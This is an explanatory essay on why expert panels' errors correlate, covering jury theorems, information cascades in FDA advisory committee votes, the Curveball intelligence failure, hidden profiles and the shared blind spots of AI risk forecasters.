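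| What we hold fixed | When the opinions are independent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | If they have no common causes at all |
| The truth | If the truth is their only common cause |
| All common causes | Always |
| All common causes and the truth | Unless the truth itself results from several members' opinions or private sources |

Condorcet's theorem, in its usual form, assumes the second kind of independence. The first rarely holds on a competent panel, because the truth influences every member's opinion. The third is the easiest to justify, but a jury theorem depends on how often members are right, so it must hold the truth fixed as well. The truth is usually, but not always, one of the common causes. In a poisoning trial, the defendant's earlier purchase of cyanide affects both the jurors' opinions and whether a murder takes place, but the murder itself may have no effect on the opinions.

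The exception in the last row can arise when a panel divides a question among specialists. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine two agents who each watch one suspect, knowing that the suspects will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. Suppose the suspects don't meet, but the first agent believes they will. The first suspect must have gone out, so the second must have stayed at home, and the second agent presumably believes there will be no meeting. Someone who knows the truth can therefore infer one agent's opinion from the other's, although the agents had no source in common.

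### Independence against competence

The example of the economists shows why, as Dietrich argued, Condorcet's premises of competence and independence are hard to defend together. If we hold fixed only whether a recession is coming, the economists may be right about most recessions and so count as competent, but the balance sheets they share make their errors correlate. If we also hold the balance sheets fixed, their errors may become independent, but they may be wrong about most recessions that begin while banks look healthy.

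Dietrich and Spiekermann keep the stronger form of independence and weaken the competence assumption. They call a problem easy if each member is more likely to be right than wrong on it, and hard if each is more likely to be wrong. Members no longer have to be competent on every problem, but problems on which they are right 60% of the time must be at least as common as those on which they are right 40% of the time, and the same must hold for every pair of rates equally far above and below 50%. A larger panel is then at least as accurate as a smaller one. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches the share of easy problems plus half the share of problems on which members are equally likely to be right or wrong.

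In one of their illustrations, each member is right with probability 1 on 10% of problems, 0.8 on 20%, 0.6 on 35%, 0.4 on 20%, 0.2 on 10% and 0 on 5%. A single member is right 57% of the time, a majority of nine 61% and a very large panel 65%. The committee is still better than its average member, but by much less than Condorcet's theorem would suggest.

The condition on pairs rules out cases like the earlier panel that was slightly misled on half of its questions, where accuracy falls towards 50% as members are added. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's version, members are right 99% of the time on half of all problems and 49% of the time on the other half. Overall, a single member and a majority of nine are both right 74% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right 63% of the time. Because accuracy falls so slowly in this example, the problem matters more for electorates than for expert committees,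 unless the hard problems mislead people more strongly.

One defence of the new competence premise is that people who are usually wrong can notice this and reverse their answers. Noticing requires feedback, which is scarce on questions about new technology. Reversing answers also doesn't help someone who is right on most problems but can't tell which ones are hard.

### What it costs to withhold evidence

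Shared evidence limits a panel's accuracy, which may be a reason to give each member different evidence. The main objection is that sharing evidence also makes each member more accurate. Dietrich and Spiekermann treat discussion and the exchange of evidence as part of the problem members face. On this view, discussion doesn't threaten their stronger form of independence, and it may turn a hard problem into an easy one. Discussion can also spread misleading evidence, so it doesn't always help.

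In the same-evidence example, each of the nine members is right 70% of the time, and their majority is right 86% of the time. Nine members with fully separate evidence could match that majority if each were right 67% of the time. Dividing up the evidence therefore improves the majority's accuracy only if it lowers each member's accuracy by less than about 3 points. With 25 members the break-even figure is 62%, so a larger drop is tolerable. An expert who receives a ninth of a technical file will probably lose more than 3 points, especially if the results make sense only when read together.

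Sharing evidence can make the average of members' estimates much more accurate, even though it raises the correlation between their errors. Suppose each test of a safeguard estimates the share of attacks the safeguard will stop, with a typical error of 24 percentage points. Each of nine members averages four test results, two shared by everyone and two private, and so typically misses by 12 points. Because half of each member's evidence is shared, the correlation ρ is 0.5, and the average of the nine estimates typically misses by 8.9 points.

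Together, the members hold 20 different results, and a plain average of those would typically miss by only 5.4 points. The panel's average is worse because it counts each shared result nine times and each private one once. If the members exchanged all their results, they would all give the same, better estimate. The correlation would rise to 1 and the effective number of judgements would fall from 1.8 to 1, but the panel's typical error would fall by 40%. The effective number measures how much a panel gains from averaging its members' estimates, not how accurate those estimates are.

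Someone who knows the overlap can also correct for it without an exchange. Robert Clemen's *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987) studies how a decision-maker can combine the opinions of experts who share some of their information. Suppose the nine estimates average 70% and the two shared results average 80%. The 18 private results must then average 60%, and all 20 results together average 62%. The best estimate is 8 points below the panel's average because the shared results raised every member's estimate. Real panellists rarely report their evidence precisely enough for this calculation, but a chair can at least ask which sources several members have used.

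### When one author selects the evidence

A common briefing is shared evidence that one source has selected and summarised for the whole panel. It adds a step between the evidence and the votes where errors can enter. Suppose the full file points the right way 90% of the time, as before, and an honest but fallible author preserves its direction in 95% of briefings. The briefing then points the right way 86% of the time. If nine members each read it with the usual 75% reliability, their majority vote will be right 82% of the time, and adding more members cannot raise that above 86%.

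An author with a stake in the answer can do much more damage without saying anything false. Suppose a safe AI model passes each test with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.4. The developer runs ten tests and reports the five best results. Nearly every safe model will have five passes to report, but so will 37% of unsafe ones.

A panel that believes the developer ran only five tests will think five passes are 32 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If it started with even odds, it will conclude that the model is 97% likely to be safe. But the developer ran ten tests and selected five passes to report, which is only 2.7 times as likely with a safe model, so the correct probability is 73%. All nine members can reason correctly from the briefing and still share the same false confidence, so asking how many tests the developer ran would help them more than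 appointing nine more members.

Even an honest briefing makes it harder to tell what the committee contributes. Members who agree with the briefing may have checked it carefully or merely accepted it, while those who disagree may know something its author doesn't or may be adding noise. Telling these possibilities apart requires a record of the briefing, the committee's own judgements and the eventual outcomes.

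### Central bankers and their staff's forecast

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, has such a record. Its members receive an economic forecast from the Federal Reserve Board's staff before they prepare their own. In *The FOMC versus the Staff* (2008), Christina Romer and David Romer tested whether the committee's forecasts contained useful information that the staff's did not. They used the forecasts that the committee published twice a year and estimated the weights that best predicted what happened:

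Outcome = a + b × staff forecast + c × committee forecast

If policymakers improve on the staff's forecast, c, the weight on the committee's forecast, should be positive. For inflation and unemployment, the Romers found that the best weights were close to 1 on the staff's forecast and close to 0 on the committee's. The results for economic growth were less clear. The committee's forecasts often differed from the staff's, so it had not simply copied its briefing, but the differences did not help to predict inflation or unemployment. They did help to predict unexpected changes in interest rates, which suggests that policymakers acted on them.

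This is a demanding test, because the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks have their own economists and local business contacts. The Romers' evidence suggests that this private information either added little to the staff's forecast or was lost when members' views were combined into a published range. But the test doesn't measure the aggregation gain, because a committee can be more accurate than its average member and still add nothing to its briefing.

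In an interview with the Minneapolis Fed, Christina Romer called the work a first pass and noted that the data were limited. The two forecasts also rested on different assumptions about interest rates. The staff assumed a particular path, while each committee member assumed the policy he or she thought appropriate.

Ellison and Sargent (2012), in *A Defense of the FOMC*, object to this comparison. They suggest that policymakers feared the staff's model might be wrong and published a worst-case forecast, which they used to choose policies that would work tolerably well even then. If so, the committee's figures should be less accurate than the staff's, because they describe a worst case rather than the most likely outcome. Ellison and Sargent show that a simple economic model with such policymakers can reproduce the Romers' findings. This makes their explanation possible, but doesn't establish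 that members actually prepared their forecasts this way.

*The FOMC versus the staff, revisited* (Binder and Wetzel, 2018) found that policymakers had improved on the staff's forecasts in more recent years, and that they added more when economic conditions were poor or uncertain. This may be because forecasting models are least reliable in unusual conditions, when members' other sources of information are worth more. The Romers' result therefore doesn't show that a well-briefed committee can never improve on its briefing.

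### One source behind many agencies

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. They stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons and described mobile factories for producing them. After the invasion of 2003, investigators found neither. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported on the failure in March 2005.

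According to the commission, nearly all the information about the mobile factories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. He spoke to a foreign intelligence service, which passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency. That agency circulated almost a hundred reports from him without establishing whether he was reliable. A few other sources seemed to support him, but the agency had labelled one of them a fabricator five months before the estimate, which still included that source's claims.

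The agencies' agreement about the factories was therefore little stronger as evidence than Curveball's word alone. Another agency working from the same reports would probably have agreed too. The agencies also all assumed that Iraq was hiding something, because it had run weapons programmes before and had deceived inspectors. This made Curveball's detailed account easier to believe.

Part of the problem was the information the agencies shared with one another. Parts of the CIA doubted Curveball, but many of the people who relied on him did not hear of those doubts. Even careful readers of the circulated reports would therefore have been more confident than if they had seen the complete file. The commission also criticised the daily intelligence briefings for the president and other senior officials. Their repeated, dramatic headlines encouraged correlation neglect by making very few sources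 look like many confirming reports.

The commission investigated this estimate because it had failed, so the case doesn't show how often a common source misleads a group of agencies. The same estimate also covered Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, which most agencies believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had its own centrifuge specialists, thought this unlikely, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The tubes turned out to be for conventional rockets. The estimate recorded the two dissents but adopted the majority's view.

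## Herding and what members say to one another

Members of a panel can also lose their independence during the meeting. A member whose own reading of the evidence is that a model is unsafe may still vote "safe" after hearing two colleagues do so. Timid members may herd like this, but in some circumstances rational ones will too, and later votes then carry no information.

### How an information cascade starts

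In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, in a separate paper, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch analysed people who decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose but not why. In both papers' models, everyone after the first few may end up copying earlier choices. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch called this an informational cascade.

Suppose nine members vote aloud, in turn, on whether a model is safe. Before anyone looks at the evidence, safe and unsafe are equally likely. Each member has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. If the earlier votes and a member's own evidence balance out, the member votes with his or her own evidence. The model is unsafe, but the first two members have misleading evidence.

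- The first member has only her own evidence and votes "safe". The others can infer what that evidence was.
- The second member's evidence also points to "safe", and he votes accordingly. If it had pointed to "unsafe", it would have cancelled out the first vote and he would have voted "unsafe", so his vote also reveals his evidence.
- The third member has evidence that the model is unsafe. The first two votes make "safe" (7/3)², or about 5.4, times as likely as "unsafe". Her own evidence reduces this to 7/3, which still means a 70% chance that the model is safe. She votes "safe", as she would have done with any evidence, so her vote reveals nothing.
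- The fourth member knows this and disregards the third vote. He therefore faces the same choice as the third member and also votes "safe", and so does everyone after him.

If the first two members vote that an unsafe model is safe, the panel votes 9–0 that it is safe, even if the other seven all have evidence that it is unsafe. None of the seven has reasoned badly, because each is more likely to be right by following the first two votes. But a vote based on a member's private evidence would have helped later members, and a member who simply votes for the more probable answer ignores that benefit.

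If the first two votes differ, they cancel out and the third member starts afresh. A cascade therefore begins with the first pair of members (first and second, third and fourth, and so on) who agree. Both members of a pair have correct evidence with probability 0.49, both have misleading evidence with probability 0.09, and they differ with probability 0.42. If all four pairs differ, the ninth member decides. This gives:

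P(majority right) = 0.49 × (1 + 0.42 + 0.42² + 0.42³) + 0.42⁴ × 0.7 = 0.840

Nine members who vote in turn are right 84% of the time, compared with 90% if they vote at the same time. Voting in turn makes them about as accurate as five independent members, and adding more voters would never raise their accuracy above 0.49/0.58, or 84.5%.

Voting in turn also makes unanimity much weaker evidence. The nine members are unanimous whenever the first two agree, which happens 58% of the time, and a unanimous verdict is right 84% of the time. If they voted at once, they would be unanimous only 4% of the time, but their unanimous verdicts would almost never be wrong. An outsider who treats a unanimous roll call as nine separate confirmations is making an error called correlation neglect.

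An expert who votes first can start a cascade alone. If one of the nine members is right 90% of the time, everyone knows it, and she votes first, every later member will follow her regardless of their own evidence. The panel will then be right 90% of the time, compared with 93% for a simultaneous majority vote.

Cascades are also easy to break. If that expert instead votes third, after two "safe" votes, and has evidence that the model is unsafe, she should vote "unsafe", because her evidence outweighs both of theirs. Real committees also differ from the cascade model in that members usually discuss the question before they vote, so they know more about one another's reasons than they could learn from the votes alone. Only voting records can show how often experts on such a committee give up their own judgement.

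### Voting in turn and voting at once at the FDA

The advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have left such records. The agency convenes these panels of outside experts for advice on difficult applications to sell new drugs and medical devices. Members receive briefings from the FDA and the manufacturer, question both, discuss the product among themselves, usually for most of a day, and then vote on specific questions. The FDA doesn't have to follow the result, but it follows 82% of majority recommendations and 97% of unanimous ones, according to Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou's *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*. It therefore matters how a committee becomes unanimous.

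Until the summer of 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted in turn around the table, and many gave their reasons as they voted. In 1999, when the chair of one committee called for a vote on the painkiller Vioxx, the member he asked to begin replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." From August 2007, members voted at the same time, at first often by show of hands and later by machine, and only afterwards read their votes into the record and explained them. The FDA's final guidance, *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), cites Banerjee's model of herding and warns that earlier votes may influence later ones, "perhaps even subconsciously". It rejects secret ballots because the public should be able to connect each opinion with the expert who holds it.

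*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) uses a switch from voting in turn to voting simultaneously to estimate how much committee members had herded. Newham and Midjord collected 10,466 votes on 813 yes-or-no questions about drugs from the transcripts of meetings between 1996 and August 2014. Members had voted in turn on 375 of the questions and simultaneously on the other 438. The share of unanimous votes was 48% when members voted in turn and 29% when they voted simultaneously.

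That drop could have other causes, so Newham and Midjord built a statistical model of how members vote. In the model, each member has private evidence of varying strength and votes "yes" if a favourable answer seems probable enough. Some members rely only on their own evidence, while others also take earlier votes into account. Nobody can herd when everyone votes at once, so Newham and Midjord used those votes to estimate how accurate and how cautious members are. They then used the order of "yes" and "no" votes in the older meetings to estimate how many members took earlier votes into account. The seating plan set the voting order, which had no apparent connection with members' education or whether they were regular members.

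Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but only about 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted differently alone. Members who took earlier votes into account cast herd votes a little under a fifth of the time. The rate is this low because earlier votes often agree with a member's own evidence, and when they don't, that evidence may be strong enough to outweigh them.

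Temporary members were more likely than regular members to take earlier votes into account (55% compared with 38%, each give or take 6 or 7 points). First-time members were especially likely to side with the majority of votes already cast. The estimate for patient representatives was the lowest, at 32%, but also the least precise. Education and gender made little difference. The FDA often appoints temporary members for their special knowledge of a product or disease, so the members most likely to know something the others don't may also defer the most. Their deference is partly reasonable, since regular members had the most accurate private judgements on average.

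Even 9% is enough to change the results. In Newham and Midjord's simulations, herding raised the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 25% when the two answers started out equally likely, and from 29% to 43% when "yes" started out 80% likely. These increases of 16 and 14 points are not far below the 19-point difference in the actual votes. The simulated committees were also less accurate when they voted in turn, especially if members' private evidence was weak or they treated earlier votes as independent when some of those voters had herded.

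### Did members herd, or did they discuss more?

Newham and Midjord's model leaves out the discussion before the vote. Chan and Markou argue that the new procedure changed that discussion too. A member who will hear the others vote and explain themselves can stay quiet during the discussion. If everyone votes at once, the discussion is members' last chance to learn what their colleagues know before voting, so they have a reason to ask questions.

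Chan and Markou studied 563 meetings on drugs and devices from 1999 to 2016, in which committees voted on 1,091 questions. The share of unanimous votes fell from 45% to 26%. After they allowed for differences in the products, questions and committees, the estimated fall was from 45% to 32%.

To measure how varied a discussion was, they used software that represents each word as a point in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together. A discussion counted as more varied if its words were more spread out. Discussions became more varied after the change, and votes were less often unanimous after more varied discussions. Together, these two relationships accounted for 52.5% of the adjusted fall in unanimity. Speaking time also became more equal, and the share of questions that addressed a committee member by name rose from 8% to 10%.

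Once Chan and Markou took the discussion into account, the rest of the fall was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. But their estimate is too imprecise to rule out herding, since it is also compatible with a remaining effect as large as the whole adjusted fall. Herding should also make members' votes depend on the order in which they vote, whereas a broader discussion would not. Newham and Midjord found weak evidence of this under the old procedure, when members matched the preceding vote slightly more often the later they voted. Herding and the broader discussion probably each explain part of the fall.

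The new procedure may not have caused the broader discussions. In its guidance, the FDA also told chairs to encourage a "robust discussion" before the vote and to ask every member for their views, so that members would hear any important concern in time. Chairs who followed this advice would have held broader discussions even if members had still voted in turn. The measure of variety also can't show whether members contributed private knowledge or merely covered more of the briefing.

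The old procedure also let members answer slightly different questions. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, read the transcripts of 38 votes from the last two and a half years before the change. In February 2005, after Vioxx's manufacturer had withdrawn it, a committee narrowly voted that the drug's benefits and risks justified selling it. Of the 17 "yes" votes, one was for a lower dose, one was for children only, and two were subject to unspecified restrictions. Those four votes were enough to decide the result.

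Another of their cases shows that a member can change a vote after listening to others without information being lost. In a 2005 vote on a warning label for the drug formoterol, one member switched from "no" to "yes" because colleagues had already voiced the reservation behind the "no". The switch made the tally more one-sided, but the FDA could still read the reservation in the record.

### Were the recommendations better?

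Less agreement is an improvement only if it leads to better advice. Chan and Markou followed 215 drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. They counted three kinds of later safety problem: withdrawals over safety or effectiveness, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US drug label), and stricter versions of existing boxed warnings.

| Later problem | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
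|---|---|---|
| Drug withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Boxed warning added to a drug approved without one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Existing boxed warning made stricter | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they had not simply become stricter. Chan calls decisions by simultaneous voting "more than twice as effective" in Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions* and cites the withdrawal rates.

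Eleven withdrawals are too few to support that claim. Even if the procedure made no difference, at least six of the eleven would fall among the earlier drugs about one time in ten. Older drugs have also had more time for problems to emerge. When Chan and Markou accounted for time on the market, only the decline in new boxed warnings remained statistically significant. The estimate for stricter warnings was in the opposite direction but very imprecise.

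The decline in new boxed warnings has more than one possible explanation. The counts in the table imply that 39% of the earlier drugs already had a boxed warning when the FDA approved them, compared with 53% of the later ones. The totals are almost equal, at 59% and 57%, once warnings added after approval are included. The main change was therefore that warnings came sooner. Better committee discussions may have revealed the risks earlier, or the FDA may have become quicker to require warnings after the controversy over Vioxx.

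A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations, because nearly all the committees changed procedure at the same time and none kept the old one to serve as a control group. Other changes around August 2007 could also have contributed. Urfalino and Costa note that the FDA was tightening its rules on members' financial ties to drug companies, and that Congress was drafting a new law on the agency's powers and funding. Chan and Markou's main findings held when they looked only at the three years on either side of the change, compared meetings with the same chair, or required most members to have served in both periods. These checks make a gradual trend or a change of membership a less likely explanation, but they can't rule out other reforms that affected every committee at once.

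Also, the comparison can reveal bad drugs that a committee recommended but not good drugs that it rejected, since few of those ever reach the market. The new procedure could have made committees more or less likely to reject good drugs, and these figures would not show it.

A separate study of device panels found no increase in disagreement after a 2010 reform introduced blind voting. Gibbs and Gibbs (2018), in *PMA Advisory Panels*, compared 37 panels held before the reform with 52 held after it. They expected more evenly split votes, but the average share of "yes" votes rose from 71% to 80%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the same time, panels stopped voting on whether the FDA should approve a device and began voting separately on its safety, its effectiveness and whether its benefits outweighed its risks.

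How those panels voted before 2010 is also uncertain. Gibbs and Gibbs write that members announced their votes in turn, but Chan and Markou's transcripts show that the committees stopped doing so in August 2007, and AuntMinnie's *FDA changes PMA advisory panel process* reports that the 2010 reform replaced a show of hands. If many of the earlier panels already voted simultaneously, Gibbs and Gibbs were partly comparing one set of simultaneous votes with another.

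### Facts that only one member knows

When members vote at the same time, they can't copy one another's votes, but this doesn't bring out information that nobody mentions. Psychologists have found that groups spend much of their time discussing what every member already knows.

Suppose a panel of four has twelve test results on an AI model. Every member has seen the same four reassuring results, plus two worrying ones that no other member has seen. Each member therefore has four reasons to call the model safe and two to call it unsafe, so all four vote "safe", though they vote simultaneously and haven't influenced one another. Yet the panel as a whole has eight worrying results and only four reassuring ones. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the correct answer becomes visible only when members combine what they know.

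An ordinary discussion may not reveal that the worrying results outnumber the reassuring ones. If each member mentions each result they have seen with probability 0.3, a result that all four have seen comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76, while a result that only one has seen comes up with probability 0.3. On average, the members will mention three of the four reassuring results and 2.4 of the eight worrying ones. Each member then knows of four reassuring results and, on average, 3.8 worrying ones, so their evidence still leans slightly towards "safe", even though nobody is hiding anything.

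Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this problem in a 1985 experiment. Groups of four students chose between three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom had more good qualities than the others. When every student read the complete profiles, 67% preferred the best candidate before discussion, and 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, Stasser and Titus divided the information so that each student saw only some of the best candidate's good qualities. Fewer than a quarter of these students preferred the best candidate before discussion, and only 18% of their groups chose that candidate. These groups had all the necessary information between them, but they chose no better after discussion than their average member had before it.

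Later experiments confirmed the effect. A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod covered 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more shared than unshared information, by two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had the full information. Groups that brought up more of their unshared information made better decisions, and it made no difference whether they talked in person or through computers.

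In these experiments, the researchers arranged for the shared information to point to the wrong answer, so the results don't show how often this happens on real panels. A panel loses little by dwelling on shared facts if they already point to the right answer.

Social pressure can add to the bias. Chan and Markou cite earlier research suggesting that people who repeat shared facts make one another look competent, while someone who raises an unfamiliar fact has to explain it and may be received poorly. Consistent with this, FDA discussions were more varied when members had served together more often. They were also more varied when members came from a wider range of professions.

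Discussion can help even when members have no private knowledge to share, because they can question the people who prepared their briefing. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) studied FDA committee meetings from 2007 to 2020. They used machine learning to classify statements by FDA staff and company representatives as evidence for or against a product, and estimated how members' beliefs changed in response. They estimated that without this stage of the meeting, the chance of a correct recommendation would have been more than 10 percentage points lower in eight of the fifteen committees.

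This benefit can't come from members pooling private facts, because Canen and Iaryczower's model assumes that members have none. The estimated size of the benefit also depends on the model, since nobody can directly observe whether most of these products deserved approval.

### Speaking order and dissent

Committee members who vote simultaneously still speak one at a time. In *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, Broniatowski and Magee (2013) examined the FDA panel on heart and circulation devices from 1997 to 2005, when it used both sequential and simultaneous voting. Seating determined the order in which members spoke. Those who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority under both procedures, although the evidence for simultaneous votes was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

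A cascade would produce the opposite pattern, with later members joining the majority. But Broniatowski and Magee included only votes that divided the panel. A complete cascade ends in unanimity, so their sample excludes the meetings where herding would have been strongest. They suggest that a social dynamic in the discussion may be responsible for the pattern they found. Simultaneous voting would not remove such a dynamic. Perhaps early speakers set the terms of the debate, and members with different concerns find that the others have already made up their minds.

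The pattern may not extend to other committees. In Newham and Midjord's much larger set of votes on drugs, a member's seat had no clear connection with whether the member sided with the majority so far, whichever procedure the committee used.

How much members speak is also related to how they vote. Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, counted the words of voting members at 49 meetings between 2011 and 2016. The average member spoke about 1,250 words. An extra 1,000 words was associated with about 45% higher odds of dissenting or abstaining, after adjusting for members' profession, experience and certainty about the device. Members who disagree with the majority have more to explain, and others may question them for longer, so talking itself probably doesn't cause dissent.

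## Where AI risk experts' errors overlap

Researchers could search thousands of votes by the FDA's advisory committees for signs of herding. They have much less data on the experts who advise on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most of the outcomes that worry these experts haven't happened, so nobody can yet say whose forecasts about those outcomes were wrong. But there is evidence about where the experts get their opinions and how much they disagree, and the results of a few dozen of their shorter-range forecasts are now known.

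### Common sources of opinion

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues traced how the AI safety research community formed. Its members came together around the ideas of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) and AI safety itself. These ideas developed and spread through online community-building (including career advice and web forums), AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

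AI risk experts can make the same errors because they share forums, career advice, prizes and funders. A forum puts the same arguments in front of many people in the same week. Career advice and prizes affect who enters the field and what newcomers study. A funder can have a similar effect without changing anyone's mind if it mostly supports people who already find a certain kind of risk plausible.

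Agreement within a field is hard to interpret when people's views affect whether they join it. Suppose the arguments for AI risk convince 30% of the people who study them if the risk is real and 20% if it isn't, and only the convinced join the field. The share of people convinced is then weak evidence about the risk, but agreement among nine people in the field is no evidence, because all nine would be convinced either way. People who build AI systems for a living may have selected themselves the other way, for finding the arguments unconvincing.

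Experts with different job titles can share a common background. According to Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, members of the community that Ahmed studied work throughout the tech industry, academia and policy organisations. A panel with one member from each could look varied even if all three had learned about the subject from the same forums. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related complaint that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have given up some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

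All this shows how opinions can spread, but it doesn't measure how strongly anyone's errors correlate, and a shared education passes on knowledge as well as mistakes. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, the interviewer asked safety researchers to answer from their own model of the world, without deferring to other people's opinions. The request suggests some concern about deference in the field, but it doesn't show how common deference was.

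### Two camps

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave 169 people ample opportunity to settle their differences through argument between June and October 2022. If everyone in the field just followed everyone else, arguments that long would end in agreement. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that some participants were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, while the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods.

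Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made others more accurate. The experts gave much higher probabilities of human extinction from AI than the superforecasters did. The two groups' estimates were still far apart after months of debate and millions of written words.

That is good evidence against herding between the groups, but it doesn't show whether herding happens within them, or whether members of one group make the same mistakes for other reasons.

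In a later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) questioned 111 experts, mostly academics, and found that their beliefs tend to cluster around two views. One is that AI is a controllable tool. People who think catastrophic risks are overstated also tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that we can always turn them off if they misbehave. The other view is that AI is an agent that may escape control. People who expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation also tend to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

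Experts who held the second set of beliefs knew more of the safety literature. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not having read the research. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The relationship was not always strong. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with quite different goals would seek the same means, had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated.

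Safety researchers were less familiar with some standard machine-learning methods. Each camp may therefore have its own shared blind spots.

The survey is weak evidence of how sharply the field divides. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. The average scores for safety researchers are all consistent with a group of only seven respondents, and most of the safety researchers came through one Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey. Field's analysis links any two beliefs with a correlation of at least 0.25, which is a weak correlation. Experts spread evenly along a single scale from relaxed to alarmed could produce the same pattern as two separate groups.

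Field also asked participants to read one of four short texts, ranging from an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell to a news article that didn't mention catastrophic risk. None of the texts changed opinions much. Field takes this as a sign of settled worldviews, but only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so it could have missed anything but a large effect.

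A field can be split between camps and still have highly correlated errors within each. Suppose experts typically miss by 12 percentage points, with an error correlation of 0.6 between members of the same camp and 0.2 between members of different camps. The formula for the effective number of judgements then gives:

| Panel | Effective number of judgements | Typical error of the average (points) |
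|---|---|---|
| Ten members from one camp | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| Any number from one camp, at most | 1.7 | 9.3 |
| One member from each camp | 1.7 | 9.3 |
| Five members from each camp | 2.3 | 8.0 |
| Any number, half from each camp, at most | 2.5 | 7.6 |

Two experts from opposite camps are as useful as an unlimited number from one camp only if the correlation between the camps' errors is low. Disagreement between the camps doesn't show that it is. If one camp says 10%, the other says 25% and the right answer is 60%, they disagree widely, but both are much too low. Only questions with known answers can reveal such shared errors.

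### Errors on questions with known answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for several of them. The percentages in the first four rows of the table are the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened. The last two rows compare median forecasts for 2024 with the outcome.

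| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| AI score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened |
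| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters were further off, giving the four AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%.

Both groups also expected too much of climate technology. Despite their different training and methods, both were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, so averaging the two groups' forecasts would not have cancelled their errors.

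The experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. This may partly explain why the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

Four surprises about AI are also weaker evidence than they look. A single outcome with a probability of 25% proves little when it happens. If the four questions were independent, the experts' figures would imply only a 0.2% chance that all four events would happen. But the same rapid improvement in language models affected all four questions, so the forecasters' record on AI is closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

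The median of participants' forecasts still beat most individuals, improving accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. If individual scores follow a normal curve, the median did better than about 84% of participants. Even a median this accurate can share the group's common errors. The gain covers all 38 questions, which range from bioweapons to renewable energy, so it doesn't show how much the median helped on AI.

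Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, a committee that is much more accurate than its average member may be no more accurate than a simple extension of the current trend.

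The scores also don't show which forecaster or camp to follow on existential risk, because the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero.

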